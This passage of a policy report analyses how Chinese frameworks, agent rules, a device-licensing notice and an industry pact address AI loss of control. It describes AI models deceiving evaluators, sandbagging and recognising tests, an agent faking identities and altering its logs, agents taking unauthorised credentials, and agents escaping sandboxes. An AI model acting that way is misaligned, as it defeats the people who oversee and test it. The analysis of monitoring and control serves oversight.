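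Checks by outsiders would help somewhat, because a second tester with different methods has a better chance of catching a model that has learned to recognise the first one's tests. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, told China Central Television that the approach combines companies' own assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told the same broadcaster that regular professional testing of models' safety guardrails is among the gaps still to fill.

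Hu writes that protections have to work independently of the model, since instructing a model not to use the internet is no substitute for cutting its connection. Hu also recommends that people confirm any operation involving money, important data or production equipment, and that highly autonomous models face independent tests before release. Developers would repeat these tests after a major update or whenever a model gains new tools or permissions. According to Hu, China's methods for evaluating models during development, testing their high-risk autonomous abilities and monitoring them after deployment all need more work. Evasion is most likely to show up in these areas.

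The third framework is still vaguest about the most serious scenario, a general escape from human control. This scenario belongs to the category of derivative risks, and all the technical countermeasures for that category take up about one page of the Chinese text. The same page also covers AI's effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. Page counts are a crude measure, but the wording of the principles is vague too. TC260 wants China to "promote the building" of laws, monitoring and emergency systems, and to study common guidelines for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, but it does not say who should build what or by when.

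There are decent reasons for this. Nobody knows how to guarantee control over an AI much more capable than people, so a framework that listed confident remedies would be misleading. The practical measures against evasion may also be the best available protection against the larger danger. If an AI must get past many companies' isolation, permissions and monitoring before it can threaten human control in general, each of those barriers helps, even if the framework says little about the final stage.

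The defence works best if AI improves gradually, because the barriers will then catch early failures and each new version of the framework can improve on the last. Wen Yuheng, an AI law scholar, takes roughly this view in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Wen describes the three versions as an effort to adapt to fast-changing technology, and argues that specific risks identified during innovation should determine the level of safety measures. But TC260 has warned of a sudden leap and of AI that speeds up its own improvement. If either warning is right, the important risks may not be identifiable until late, and a yearly revision could come after the harm has occurred.

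More specific limits are possible even without knowing how to control a far more capable AI. Li reports that a speaker at the October conference proposed four: AI may plan but not rewrite its ultimate goals, improve itself but not approve its own improvement, use resources but not expand them, and call tools but not extend its own permissions. The limits on resources and permissions cover behavior close to what companies can already log and block from outside the model. The limit on self-improvement is mainly a matter of company procedure, with a named person approving an AI system's changes to itself or its successor before they take effect. The limit on goals is the hardest to enforce, because no one can determine a model's ultimate goal from its code, and a model that conceals its abilities might also conceal a changed goal.

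## Do these texts treat AI as something with goals or as a faulty product?

A limit on an AI system's ultimate goals makes sense only if the system has goals, but the CAC and its co-signatories wrote the 2023 generative AI measures as if it had none. Under Article 2, the measures apply to the use (利用) of generative AI technology to offer the public a service, which treats AI as a tool. The measures define a provider and a user, and most of the duties concern what the service generates. If a chatbot insults a national hero, the CAC deals with the company, much as it would with a website that published an offending article. Senior experts often describe AI in the same way. According to Yicai, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told a Shanghai forum in July 2026 that the basic position is to treat AI as an advanced productive force.

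TC260's frameworks describe AI differently. In 2024 and 2025 the committee wrote of AI that might become self-aware and seek power, and in 2026 of an agent that forms an intention to attack while pursuing a legitimate task. Read literally, these phrases describe something with its own aims. They could also be shorthand for a machine that departs from its instructions, just as people say that a car "refuses" to start. The two readings call for different remedies. A company can repair a faulty product and expect the repair to hold, but something with its own aims might resist repair, so the company would have to contain it first.

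### What the wording and its placement suggest

TC260 opened the risk chapter of Framework 3.0 with three descriptions of AI, one for each category of risk. As a product of information technology, TC260 wrote, AI has "technical defects or weaknesses" (技术缺陷或弱点), which are inherent risks. As a "technical tool" (技术工具), it brings application risks when people misuse it. As a science that simulates and extends human intelligence, it disrupts society and might even escape human control, and these are derivative risks. A passage's category therefore suggests which description the drafters had in mind.

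| Chinese wording | Meaning | Version | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 产生自我意识，寻求外部权力 | Develops self-awareness, seeks external power | 2024 and 2025 | Application risk in 2024, apparently derivative in 2025 |
| 行为偏离预期 | Behaviour departs from expectations | 2026 | Inherent risk, under models |
| 自发生成网络攻击意图 | Spontaneously forms an intention to launch a cyberattack | 2026 | Application risk, under cybersecurity |
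| 脱离人类控制 | Escapes human control | 2026 | Derivative risk |

The best evidence of a change is a phrase that TC260 reused. In the 2025 version, which Tsinghua CISS quotes in its glossary, AI "autonomously acquires external resources" (自主获取外部资源) shortly before it becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. The 2026 version uses nearly the same words in its clause on behaviour that departs from expectations, where the model acquires system permissions and outside resources "without authorisation" (不经授权) to complete a task. TC260 recast part of a scenario about a power-seeking machine as an access-control problem and listed it among the defects of models.

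"Departs from expectations" is the language of product testing, since it compares what a machine does with what people expected. But TC260 also used two words that are hard to use without implying a purpose. It wrote in the same clause that models may "actively" (主动) deceive evaluators and, in the box below it, that some "strategically" (策略性) perform worse in tests.

The clause on cyberattacks goes further by describing an agent that "spontaneously forms an intention", yet it belongs to the category that TC260 introduced by describing AI as a tool. The drafters may have chosen this wording because a neighbouring clause covers attackers who give an AI system orders in ordinary language, and they needed a way to describe an attack that nobody had ordered. The phrase makes that distinction without requiring any theory of machine minds. The box on such attacks attributes them to "abnormal reasoning"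 (异常推理), which sounds much more like a fault.

The 2025 passage on self-awareness is harder to read as describing a faulty product, because even the Chinese text ends with AI seeking to compete with humans for control (谋求与人类争夺控制权), which no ordinary defect would make it do. The Chinese heading has 自我意识 ("self-awareness") in quotation marks, which suggests some distance from the idea, but the sentence below it does not. The English version drops the quotation marks. It also says these developments "could drive" AI to seek power, while the Chinese only lists one development after another, so the English makes a stronger claim about AI's motives.

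CAICT, a government think tank, seems to take AI self-awareness fairly literally. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT listed self-awareness as a "frontier risk" of models, next to "alignment resistance", and cited a case of AI agents conversing in a non-human language. The example is weak because computers routinely exchange signals that people cannot read.

Hu Naying, who works at the same institute, is more careful. Hu describes a model that created false identities to get malicious code into a real open-source project, then altered its activity records when people questioned it. Hu writes that such "deception" does not prove a human-like intention but can still do real harm.

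Zeng Yi, an AI professor at Renmin University, takes a position between the two readings. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise, agents from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People had set the agents' goal, and the agents chose how to pursue it. Zeng told China Central Television that AI learns such methods from the many examples of unethical human behavior online, and that the AI had no wish to hurt anyone. In his account, AI has goals, but people supply them, and the danger comes from how AI pursues them.

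Zeng's account fits the 2026 framework best. The clauses on model behaviour and cyberattacks both describe an AI that oversteps to finish a task. The shorthand reading therefore fits malfunction and most of what TC260 wrote about evasion. The literal reading fits only TC260's 2024 and 2025 descriptions of a general loss of human control, in which an AI wants control for itself.

### Can an AI be responsible in law?

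The Hangzhou Internet Court has refused to treat an AI as a party that can make promises. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When the user objected, the chatbot generated a reply that defended the information and offered 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. A later reply acknowledged the mistake and suggested suing at the Hangzhou court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan.

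According to a January 2026 report in the legal newspaper 浙江法治报, the court held that AI is not a civil subject (民事主体) and cannot make a declaration of intent (意思表示), which a binding promise requires. The promise did not bind the company either, because an AI cannot legally act as a company's messenger or agent.

The user lost. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the court treated the chatbot's answers as a service rather than a product, so the developer would be liable only if the user could show fault and harm. In China the maker of a defective product is generally liable even without fault. "Faulty product" therefore fairly describes how TC260 analyses misbehaving models, but not how this court assigned liability. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, notes that neither side appealed and considers the fault-based approach consistent with the generative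 AI measures.

This approach could leave a gap in liability when a model evades control. Suppose a model hides a dangerous tendency from a careful developer and later wrecks another company's servers. The AI cannot be liable, and the developer may not have been at fault. But a court might well treat an agent's actions more strictly than a chatbot's wrong answer, and one internet court's ruling does not settle the law. Sarah Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, reports that Chinese courts have sometimes reached different results and that the Supreme People's Court has issued national guidance on liability for harm from AI.

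Some Chinese scholars would hold the AI itself legally responsible. From about 2018 Liu Xianquan, a criminal law professor in Shanghai, argued that a future robot acting on its own will, outside the limits of its programming, could itself commit a crime. Liu proposed punishments including deleting the robot's data, altering its program and destroying it. But the state could order a developer to do all three without treating the robot as a criminal, so the proposal would add little control over it.

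The official principle is that people remain responsible. The 2021 ethical norms call humans the party with ultimate responsibility (最终责任主体). Yu Rui, a researcher at an institute of the Ministry of Public Security, applied the same idea to agents at the October 2026 computing conference. According to Li Xinling, Yu wants agents to have digital identities so that people can recognise, verify and trace them, but said that liability must finally fall on the people, organisations and platforms behind them.

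A legislature could make AI a legal person without deciding whether it has a mind. Companies are legal persons and have no consciousness, as the American philosopher David Gunkel argues in a book that Yicai reviewed in November 2026. The reviewer thinks the practical dispute has always been about who pays. When the European Parliament proposed considering a status of "electronic person" for the most advanced autonomous robots in 2017, 156 experts signed a letter against it, and critics mainly feared that manufacturers would use the status to shift blame to their robots. The same worry applies to loss of control, since a company that can blame its model has less reason to keep it under control.

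Li Qiang, the military lawyer who proposed a definition of 失控 (loss of control) for the Tsinghua glossary, suggests that two tests international law uses to decide whether a state controls an armed group could both apply to AI systems. Under "overall control", the state must help to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, as well as funding, training or equipping it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the acts in question.

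An armed group has goals, unlike a faulty product, and the choice between the effective control and overall control tests would matter a great deal. Nobody ordered OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so nobody had effective control over the attack. OpenAI had trained the agents and set up the exercise, so it probably had overall control. Only the overall control test, which is broader, fits well with the principle that humans bear final responsibility.

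### Duties that don't depend on a mind

A regulator can avoid deciding whether an AI has goals by writing rules about its behaviour. For example, a rule could require an agent to halt within five seconds of a stop command and forbid it to alter the program that carries out the command. An inspector could check both requirements in the system's logs. If the agent had disabled the program, the company would have broken the rule, whether the agent "wanted" to keep running or had only learned that finishing tasks earns a higher score.

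Duties to test and monitor AI can be the same whether a text treats it as something with goals or as a faulty product. The developer tests whether the model exceeds its permissions, the operator watches for attempts to do so, and neither has to explain why such attempts occur.

A company could follow any of these texts without taking a view on whether AI is conscious. Li Qiang's definition does not mention minds or motives. *All Governances Papers*, from Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests AI models, describes a scheme that grades loss of control from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict". The 2025 framework called on developers to test regularly whether a model might pose a risk of "technical loss of control" (技术失控). In 2026, a 90-page TC260 report proposed limits on agents' behaviour and autonomy, along with ways for people to intervene, according to the summary in AI Safety in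 China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

The harder change for Chinese regulators is moving from governing content to governing behaviour, which Zhong Chun of Jinan University called for in Time Weekly in July 2026. Drafters will naturally write rules about text if they think of AI as a tool for producing it. Thinking of AI as a machine that acts would lead them to ask what it can reach and who can stop it, and they could still regard it as a machine.

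### A fault that disappears during the test

A serious objection to defining duties by behaviour is that a model may behave differently when it is tested. Product safety rules assume that a fault is present during testing as well as in use, as a crack in a brake disc would be. But TC260's own examples include models that recognised a test and changed their behaviour. If such a model passes, it may be safe or may only have recognised the test.

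More testing of the same kind does not help much. If the tests are all recognisable as tests, passing them is weak evidence of how the model will behave in actual use. Retraining can even make matters worse. Correcting a model every time it fails might remove the bad behaviour, but it might also teach the model to recognise the test. Engineers cannot simply inspect the model to find the fault because, as TC260 acknowledges, the reasoning of these systems is so opaque that errors are difficult to trace and fix.

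Regulators have dealt before with a product built to cheat tests. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced emissions only during those tests. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road, and the European Union later made road tests compulsory for new models. Regulators needed a test that the software could not distinguish from ordinary driving, and they could design one without a theory of the car's mind.

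Duties to test AI could follow the same approach. A rule could require unannounced tests that resemble real work, and a comparison of the results with logs from actual use. It could count any unexplained difference as a failure, even if the model had passed every test. Where nobody can trust the results, the rule could rely on the outside barriers that Hu recommends, which work whether or not the model detects that it is being monitored.

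Chinese officials and experts have accepted part of this. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, told China Central Television that the content, scope and scenarios of tests should change as the technology develops. Hu wants evaluators to check whether a model stays within its limits as well as what it can do, and warns that an agent's abnormal actions can go unnoticed among many normal ones.

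The comparison with Volkswagen is limited because its engineers wrote the cheating software, which did not improve when the tests did. A more capable model may get better at telling a test from real work, possibly without its developer knowing. Test designers should therefore assume that the model will behave well whenever this helps it to pass. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting a system the "intentional stance". For example, the easiest way to predict a chess computer's moves is to suppose that it wants to win, whatever is going on inside it.

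On this basis, the assessment for generative AI services would need substantial changes, because a model could easily recognise a list of questions about subversion and discrimination as a test.

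## Have the 2026 rules on AI agents made control a legal duty?

An agent could pass that assessment and still delete a company's files. In 2026 Chinese regulators began writing rules specifically for agents. In May three agencies issued a broad set of Implementation Opinions, which discuss control at length but give regulators no new power to enforce it. In November MIIT followed with a much narrower notice on phones and other devices sold with a built-in agent. The notice works through a licence that manufacturers already need, so it comes closest to making control of an agent a legal duty.

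### Why agents got rules of their own

A chatbot can work with access only to the conversation, but an agent that answers messages, orders food and books flights needs access to the user's accounts and apps, and sometimes permission to spend money. More useful agents tend to hold more of these permissions, so their mistakes can do more damage.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can install on their own devices, spread in China in early 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), a report on the May Opinions, included a photograph from that March of OpenClaw running on a phone in Zhejiang province. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official spoke more generally, saying that phone assistants and cloud-based agents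 were coming into large-scale use and that their high autonomy and high permissions had brought privacy leaks, unauthorised operations and 行为失控 (loss of control over behaviour). TC260's 2024 framework had warned of a machine that might one day compete with humans for control, whereas the official was describing products people already had on their phones.

The China Industrial Internet Research Institute, a state research body, later described how this can happen. Its warning of 6 November 2026, quoted in People's Daily Online's *手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026), listed "unauthorised autonomous action" among ten risks of using agents. An agent that lacks permission for a task looks for credentials with higher permissions and carries on without asking the user. This leaves no approval record, even if the agent then deletes something important. It is a malfunction if the agent uses a password somebody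 carelessly left in a file, but evasion of control if the agent gets round a limit its developer set.

The government also wanted many more agents. In August 2025 the State Council set a target of over 70% adoption for agents and new kinds of smart device by 2027, and over 90% by 2030. The Opinions officially implement that plan, and much of the text promotes agents in fields from scientific research to the courts. Beijing was also protecting the industry from foreign buyers. According to *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a policy briefing, the authorities blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a Chinese-founded agent company, just over two weeks before the Opinions came out, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. The state had therefore used legal powers over the ownership of an agent company before it had any rule on who controls agents.

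### What the May Opinions ask for

The CAC, MIIT and the NDRC, China's planning commission, issued the Opinions on 8 May 2026. The Opinions define agents as intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. This definition depends on what a system can do, whereas the CAC's older filing requirement depends on a service's influence over the public. An agent that runs a company's servers and never interacts with outsiders therefore fits the definition.

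The most specific provision on control concerns who makes which decisions. It calls for clear boundaries between three kinds:

- decisions that only the user may make
- decisions that the agent may make once the user has authorised it
- decisions that the agent may make by itself

Users should keep the right to know what an agent decides by itself and the final say over those decisions. The agent should not go beyond what users have authorised.

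The Opinions do not assign any specific decisions to these groups. If a user asks an agent to tidy up a folder of old invoices, deleting a file could belong in any of the three, and a developer who put it in the last would not clearly be ignoring the text. Geopolitechs also raises the question of which group covers making payments, approving loans and controlling industrial equipment.

It is also unclear what a final say means once the agent has carried out a decision. The user can cancel a restaurant booking but may not be able to recover a payment, and an agent that takes hundreds of steps an hour will finish most of them before anyone checks them. To give users a real final say, a developer would have to delay irreversible actions or ask for confirmation first, as Hu Naying of CAICT recommends for operations involving money or important data. The right to know is similarly weak because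 the user often learns what an agent did from the agent's own report. If the agent hides or alters its records, the user will be making decisions with incomplete or false information.

Another provision concerns the ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from an agent's "non-compliant" behaviour (非合规行为). In the Chinese text, which Sinocism prints beside its translation, this sentence has no subject, so it does not say who must do it, though the Straits Times read the Opinions as requiring developers to improve their ability to intervene. The provision appears in the chapter on building up the industry, in an item on better software tools for making agents, and not in the chapter on security. The drafters seem to have intended a research goal for the whole industry, much like the better datasets they call for in the previous item.

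Even so, the four abilities are well chosen. Recovery is easy to forget, but it matters a great deal when an agent has changed a hundred files before somebody stops it. The word "non-compliant" is less helpful because it covers only behaviour that breaks rules, and an agent can defeat its user's purpose without breaking any. For example, an agent with the goal of reducing the number of customer complaints could close them unread.

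The Opinions list "loss of operational control" in an item on agents' built-in security, after data poisoning, privacy leaks, algorithm tampering and system vulnerabilities. Most of the others are things that attackers do or exploit, so the phrase most naturally means an agent that goes wrong while running, perhaps because somebody interfered with it. It could also cover an agent that resists correction, but nothing in the item suggests this. The Opinions call for research into protective technology and for the authorities to "explore" a system for evaluating agents' security, so in May 2026 there was no official security test for agents.

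### Filing and recalls for sensitive fields

The strongest measures in the Opinions apply to "sensitive sectors and key industries". The CAC and relevant regulators are to decide where agents may be used in these areas and to apply filing, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk fields, such as entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on companies' own assessments, reporting, platform rules and self-regulation.

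This would be a real improvement on the filing system for chatbots, because a regulator could keep an agent out of a hospital or a power station based on what it does there. But, as with the ethics review list, an agent's setting is only a rough guide to its power. An office agent could hold the passwords for a company's payroll and customer records and still fall in the lighter category.

Recalls make sense for a robot or a phone, whose manufacturer can be told to take it back, but they would do little about open-source software such as OpenClaw, which has no seller to recall the copies.

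According to Geopolitechs, the Opinions reflect a common view among Chinese experts that many American warnings about runaway agents are overstated. In their view, the warnings assume an agent with unlimited resources and permissions, whereas in practice people can limit its computing power, spending and access, and can switch it off. This argument is reasonable as long as the limits hold, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment that was supposed to be such a limit. The experts have described what a safe deployment should look like, but someone still has to check that each company's deployment meets that description.

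### Are the Opinions enforceable?

The official text does not support the claim, made to companies in at least one industry note written with the help of AI, that the Opinions would be enforceable from 15 July 2026. Its items on technical foundations, security, governance and self-regulation contain no starting date or penalty. The CAC said that the three bodies had "jointly issued" (联合印发) the opinions, the wording Chinese agencies use for normative documents, and Xinhua called them guidelines. A departmental rule would have come with a signed order.

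A starting date would not have changed much, because a document of this rank cannot create penalties or licences. The item on sensitive sectors stays within this limit by requiring filing, testing and recalls to follow existing laws, regulations and standards. A hospital regulator that wanted to recall an agent would need to find the power to do so elsewhere.

The July date appears to belong to a different text, the April rules on AI companions (the interim measures on human-like interactive AI services). Those rules are binding and deal with human intervention, though of a different kind.

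The Opinions therefore clearly pass only one part of the four-part test, the one that requires naming loss of control. Officials are bound to take the Opinions seriously, but the Opinions mostly do not say which company must do what, and they attach no sanction. Much of the text on control uses verbs such as "explore", "study" and "encourage".

### When a person must take over from an AI companion

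The CAC's December 2025 draft of the companion measures required providers to have a human take over the conversation when a user explicitly talked about suicide or self-harm, and to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

A takeover of this kind protects the user from a crisis that the chatbot may be handling badly. The duty applies even if the chatbot is working as its developer intended. An agent that disabled its own monitoring during an ordinary conversation would not trigger the duty. At most, the takeover helps with one kind of malfunction, in which a companion chatbot's replies make a distressed person worse.

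Still, unlike the Opinions, the draft clause specifies what triggers the duty to intervene, who must respond and what they must do. A clause on agents could likewise require the operator to take over when an agent uses a credential nobody gave it, or fails to stop within a few seconds of a command. So far, Chinese drafters have written such a duty for emotional harm, where the trigger is something a user says, which the provider can read on the screen.

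### The November notice on devices with built-in agents

MIIT published its notice on 6 November 2026. According to Xinhua, the notice applies to phones, tablets, wearables and other telecommunications devices with a preinstalled agent, and aims to tighten the management of permissions, communications, security, users' rights and how agents carry out tasks.

The notice builds on a long-standing licence. Under the State Council's Telecommunications Regulations, a phone must meet national standards and hold a network access licence before it can connect to the public network. The manufacturer submits a test report, and MIIT grants the licence or refuses it with written reasons.

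Phones with agents were already going through this process. Yicai Global's *China Clears Four More AI Agent Smartphones for Network Access* (2026) reports that the first, a Nubia phone with ByteDance's Doubao assistant, received approval in late August. Three Honor phones and one from a subsidiary of the AI company StepFun followed on 29 September. MIIT was therefore adding to the checks for a kind of product it had already allowed onto the market.

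The new requirements cover the device before it goes on sale and the agent afterwards.

| Stage | What the notice requires | Who must do it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for the licence | Verify, under the relevant standards, that agent and device work together | Device maker and agent developer |
| Testing for the licence | Assess the risk of fraud and test the device's defences against it | Device maker |
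| Identity | Give each agent a unique code, with reference to national standards | Not specified in press accounts |
| After the licence | Keep the device consistent with the version that passed | Device maker |
| Major change | Report it to MIIT and test again as required | Device maker |
| Upgrade of the agent | Submit a plan, then a report for expert assessment | Device maker |
| Use of other apps | No forced access unless the app's developer has agreed | App stores, app developers and agent developers |

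The wording on testing is firm. National Business Daily's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), which follows the notice closely, uses 须 ("must") for the verification of agents during network access testing. The wording on identity codes is softer, since agents should have one "with reference to" (参考) the national standards. Seven of these standards came out in the first half of 2026 and, according to People's Daily Online, cover matters such as identity, how agents find each other and how they call tools. An identity code helps investigators trace an agent after something has gone wrong, but it does not help anyone stop the agent.

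The notice's rule on upgrades may matter most for control. A manufacturer that wants to upgrade an agent on phones already in use must first send MIIT a plan. Li Yanzheng's report in Shanghai Securities News, *智能体终端准入新规落地* (2026), says the plan must give the timing, the number and type of users affected, and the safeguards. Li adds that some manufacturers used to release upgrades first and file the paperwork later. Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a conference in Wuzhen two days before the notice that apps had been fairly easy to regulate because officials could decide whether to allow them in a store. Agents learn, change and call on other agents, so a single decision at the start covers much less.

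According to People's Daily Online, the manufacturer then submits a second report when the upgrade is finished, and may formally release the new version to users only after MIIT has organised an expert assessment. The two steps probably mean that the upgrade is tried on a limited number of phones before general release. Outside experts would see a change to a phone agent before most users did, whereas for chatbots the 2025 standard has the company do its own new assessment after an important update.

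One large gap is that much of an agent's reasoning may run on a company's servers, where the company can replace the model without sending anything to the phone. The notice covers upgrades pushed to the device "and by other means" (等方式), which might include a new model on a server. If it doesn't, an agent could become far more capable while the phone stayed exactly as MIIT had licensed it.

### Can a phone lose its licence over an uncontrollable agent?

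MIIT can refuse a licence to a phone that fails its tests, and since November those tests have had to include the agent. Press accounts of the notice mention no separate ground for refusal, but MIIT has little need for one, because an application without the required verification would lack part of its test report. The accounts also mention no delay before the rules apply, so the notice seems to have taken effect when MIIT issued it.

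The four-part test helps to answer the harder question of whether MIIT could refuse a phone because nobody can reliably stop its agent.

The notice was issued by MIIT's General Office and is a normative document, the same rank as the May Opinions. Its legal force comes from the Telecommunications Regulations. A manufacturer could challenge it by arguing that checking an agent's behaviour is a new condition with no basis in the Regulations. MIIT could reply that the notice, by its own wording, improves the existing testing system and refines existing requirements. In any case, few phone makers would want to sue the ministry that licenses all their products, so the notice is binding in practice.

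The notice is less clear in naming the hazard. Press accounts do not mention loss of control among its terms, although MIIT's own explanation says that AI should be "controlled by people" (为人所控). The closest terms are those on managing permissions and task execution, and the ban on forcing a way into other apps. These concern agents that overstep, but the checks that the notice expressly ties to the licence cover compatibility and fraud. Fraud is mostly misuse, and compatibility testing checks whether an agent works properly on a given phone. A good compatibility test might include pressing "stop" halfway through a payment, but a test might also just confirm that the agent opens the right app.

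Whether the 2026 rules make control a legal duty depends on the standards that testers use. Xiang Ligang, who heads an industry alliance in Beijing, told Shanghai Securities News that the greatest difficulty is reliability in an open environment, where an agent faces all sorts of app screens and vague instructions. He proposed making independent security audits a mandatory national standard for agents that connect to the network, which suggests that the licence does not already require them.

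The notice is much clearer than the Opinions on the third part of the test. The device maker must test, report changes and submit upgrades, and an agent may not force access to an app whose developer has not given signed consent.

The notice is strong on the last part, a sanction or a permission that the authorities can withhold. A phone cannot lawfully go on sale for use on the network without a licence, and MIIT can also hold back an upgrade. Li reports that app stores must have non-compliant agents corrected within a set time or remove them. Manufacturers shipped about 134 million smartphones in China in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported by Yicai Global, so even a short delay would cost a large manufacturer more than any fine under a departmental rule.

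MIIT can withhold a licence if an agent misbehaves in a test that the standards prescribe. The notice is therefore the clearest case so far in which a Chinese company's permission to sell depends partly on how its agent acts. It meets all four parts of the four-part test for malfunction, though only narrowly on the hazard, but fails the second part for evasion. The published requirements include no check on whether an agent behaves differently under test or interferes with attempts to stop it.

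The notice also does not cover most of the agents that caused the alarm. Its licensing rules apply to devices with a built-in agent, so they exclude OpenClaw when a user installs it on a laptop, and they exclude a hundred agents that a company runs in a data centre. App stores have some duties for agents that people download to their phones, mainly to offer versions that suit the device, but nobody has to show MIIT how such an agent behaves before releasing it. The agents most likely to run for days with access to important systems are mostly outside the licensing system.

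### The industry pact and its automatic cut-off

Two days before the notice, twenty organisations published a Self-Discipline Pact on the Development of Agents at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) describes the pact as carrying out the part of the Opinions that called for industry self-regulation. The signatories include CAICT, Tencent, Alibaba, Huawei, Baidu and several phone makers. DeepSeek and Moonshot are not among the 18 signatories that 快科技 names, although Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a British testing sandbox in August.

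One of the pact's eight measures deals with security. Science and Technology Daily's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026) reports that the signatories are to improve their systems for risk assessment, monitoring, control of behaviour and 异常熔断, an automatic cut-off when something abnormal happens. The stated aim is to prevent unauthorised operations, privacy leaks and even loss of control over behaviour. The signatories also promise to share information about risks and respond to them jointly.

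The automatic cut-off goes further than a user's final say because it can stop an agent within a second, even if the user is asleep. It is probably the most useful measure against malfunction in any of the four texts. It would help against evasion only if it worked independently of the agent, as Hu recommends for protections in general. The pact leaves open whether it must.

Tencent seems to have partly done this. Zhu Dianjun, a vice-president of the company, told Science and Technology Daily that people can monitor its agents throughout a task and stop them, and that the system automatically blocks high-risk operations and records every use of data and tools. These are the company's own claims, and no outsider appears to have published a test of them.

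The pact is mainly about getting agents from different companies to work together, which could make control harder. If a travel-booking agent on someone's phone uses a second company's agent to compare prices, and that agent passes the booking to a third company's agent, stopping the first does not necessarily stop the others. The third company may not know that the user has changed their mind. Identity codes would show afterwards which agent did what, but stopping all three would require a common stop signal that each company had agreed to obey. Joint handling of risks would be a natural place to develop one. There is still time, since connections between different companies' agents are still in technical trials, according to Ao Li, a vice-president of CAICT.

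A signatory that ignores the pact faces no legal penalty. According to 快科技, the founding members will take the lead in following it and accept supervision by industry bodies and the public. The Opinions propose a voluntary credit rating for companies in the industry that would mark them down for concealing defects. This would add a little more pressure, but companies that expect a bad rating could presumably opt out.

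### Which kind of control has become a duty?

| Text | Legal force | Malfunction | Evasion | General loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures on human-like services, April 2026 | Binding | Harmful conversations only | No | No |
| Opinions on agents, May 2026 | Normative document with no sanction of its own | Yes, in general terms | Possibly, under "loss of operational control" | No |
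| Self-discipline pact, November 2026 | Voluntary | Yes, including an automatic cut-off | Only if the cut-off is beyond the agent's reach | No |
| MIIT notice, November 2026 | Normative document backed by a licence | Partly, for built-in agents on devices | No | No |

Control has become a legal duty for one group of products and mainly for one kind of failure. A phone maker now has to show that its built-in agent works properly before it can sell the phone, and has to go back to MIIT when the agent changes. The texts that address loss of control most directly are not binding, and neither is the agent appendix in TC260's third framework, which covers permissions and tools in much more detail than any of the four.

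The 2026 texts also treat control mostly as a matter of authorisation. They assume that the user decides what the agent may do and that the agent stays within those limits. This approach is right for a malfunction, such as an agent buying the wrong ticket, but it suits evasion much less well. An agent that looks for a password with more access when its own is refused is already ignoring the limits of its authorisation, so another rule about authorisation is unlikely to stop it. A duty aimed at that behaviour would have to fall on whoever builds the agent and controls the systems around it.

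## Does non-binding safety guidance become obligatory in practice?

A technical standard may well impose a duty on companies that build agents before a law does. Chinese agencies often begin with voluntary guidance, some of which later becomes a condition of doing business. Guidance on labelling AI-generated content went through this whole process between 2023 and 2025. Guidance on loss of control has started the same process, but so far mainly for agents offered to the public.

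### How guidance hardens

TC260's frameworks affect companies mostly by setting the agenda for standards. In January 2025, four months after the first framework, the committee published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Sheehan and Singer report that the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks just ten days after Framework 2.0. The draft of that standard came out in July 2026, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026), so the idea went from framework to draft in about ten months.

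A recommended standard is legally voluntary, but officials can make it hard to avoid by using it as their checklist. GB/T 45654-2025, the standard behind the chatbot assessment, works this way. A company could lawfully ignore it, but would then have to convince the CAC in some other way that its model was ready for launch.

An agency can also issue a rule or notice that requires companies to follow a standard, as MIIT did in November 2026 when it required tests of phone agents under the relevant standards. Regulators can then easily add duties later by changing the standard. For example, if the standard gains a test of whether an agent stops on command, phone makers will have to pass it without any change to MIIT's notice.

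The last step is to issue a mandatory standard, after which nobody may supply a product or service that does not meet it. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* argues that such a standard can matter more to a company's compliance staff than the law does, because it specifies exactly what to do.

### From a practice guide to a mandatory label

The duty to label AI-generated content predates the guidance on how to do it. The deep-synthesis provisions required labels in January 2023, and the generative AI measures repeated the requirement in August. Both left the technical details open, and TC260 quickly supplied them in a practice guide. Digital Policy Alert's *Practice Guide to Cybersecurity Standards on Generative artificial intelligence service content identification* records a draft on 8 August 2023, the end of the consultation three days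 later and the final text on 25 August.

| Date | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Deep-synthesis provisions require labels | Departmental rule |
| 15 August 2023 | Generative AI measures repeat the duty | Departmental rule |
| 25 August 2023 | TC260's practice guide explains how to label | None |
| September 2024 | Draft labelling measures | None yet |
| 28 February 2025 | GB 45438-2025 issued | Mandatory standard |
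| 14 March 2025 | Final labelling measures published | Apparently a normative document |
| 1 September 2025 | Measures and standard take effect | Both in force |

*China released new measures for labelling AI generated and synthetic content* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the broadcasting regulator issued the final measures. The agencies used a notice dated 7 March 2025, not a signed order, so the measures are probably a normative document, which cannot create penalties. Article 13 leaves punishment to existing laws and rules.

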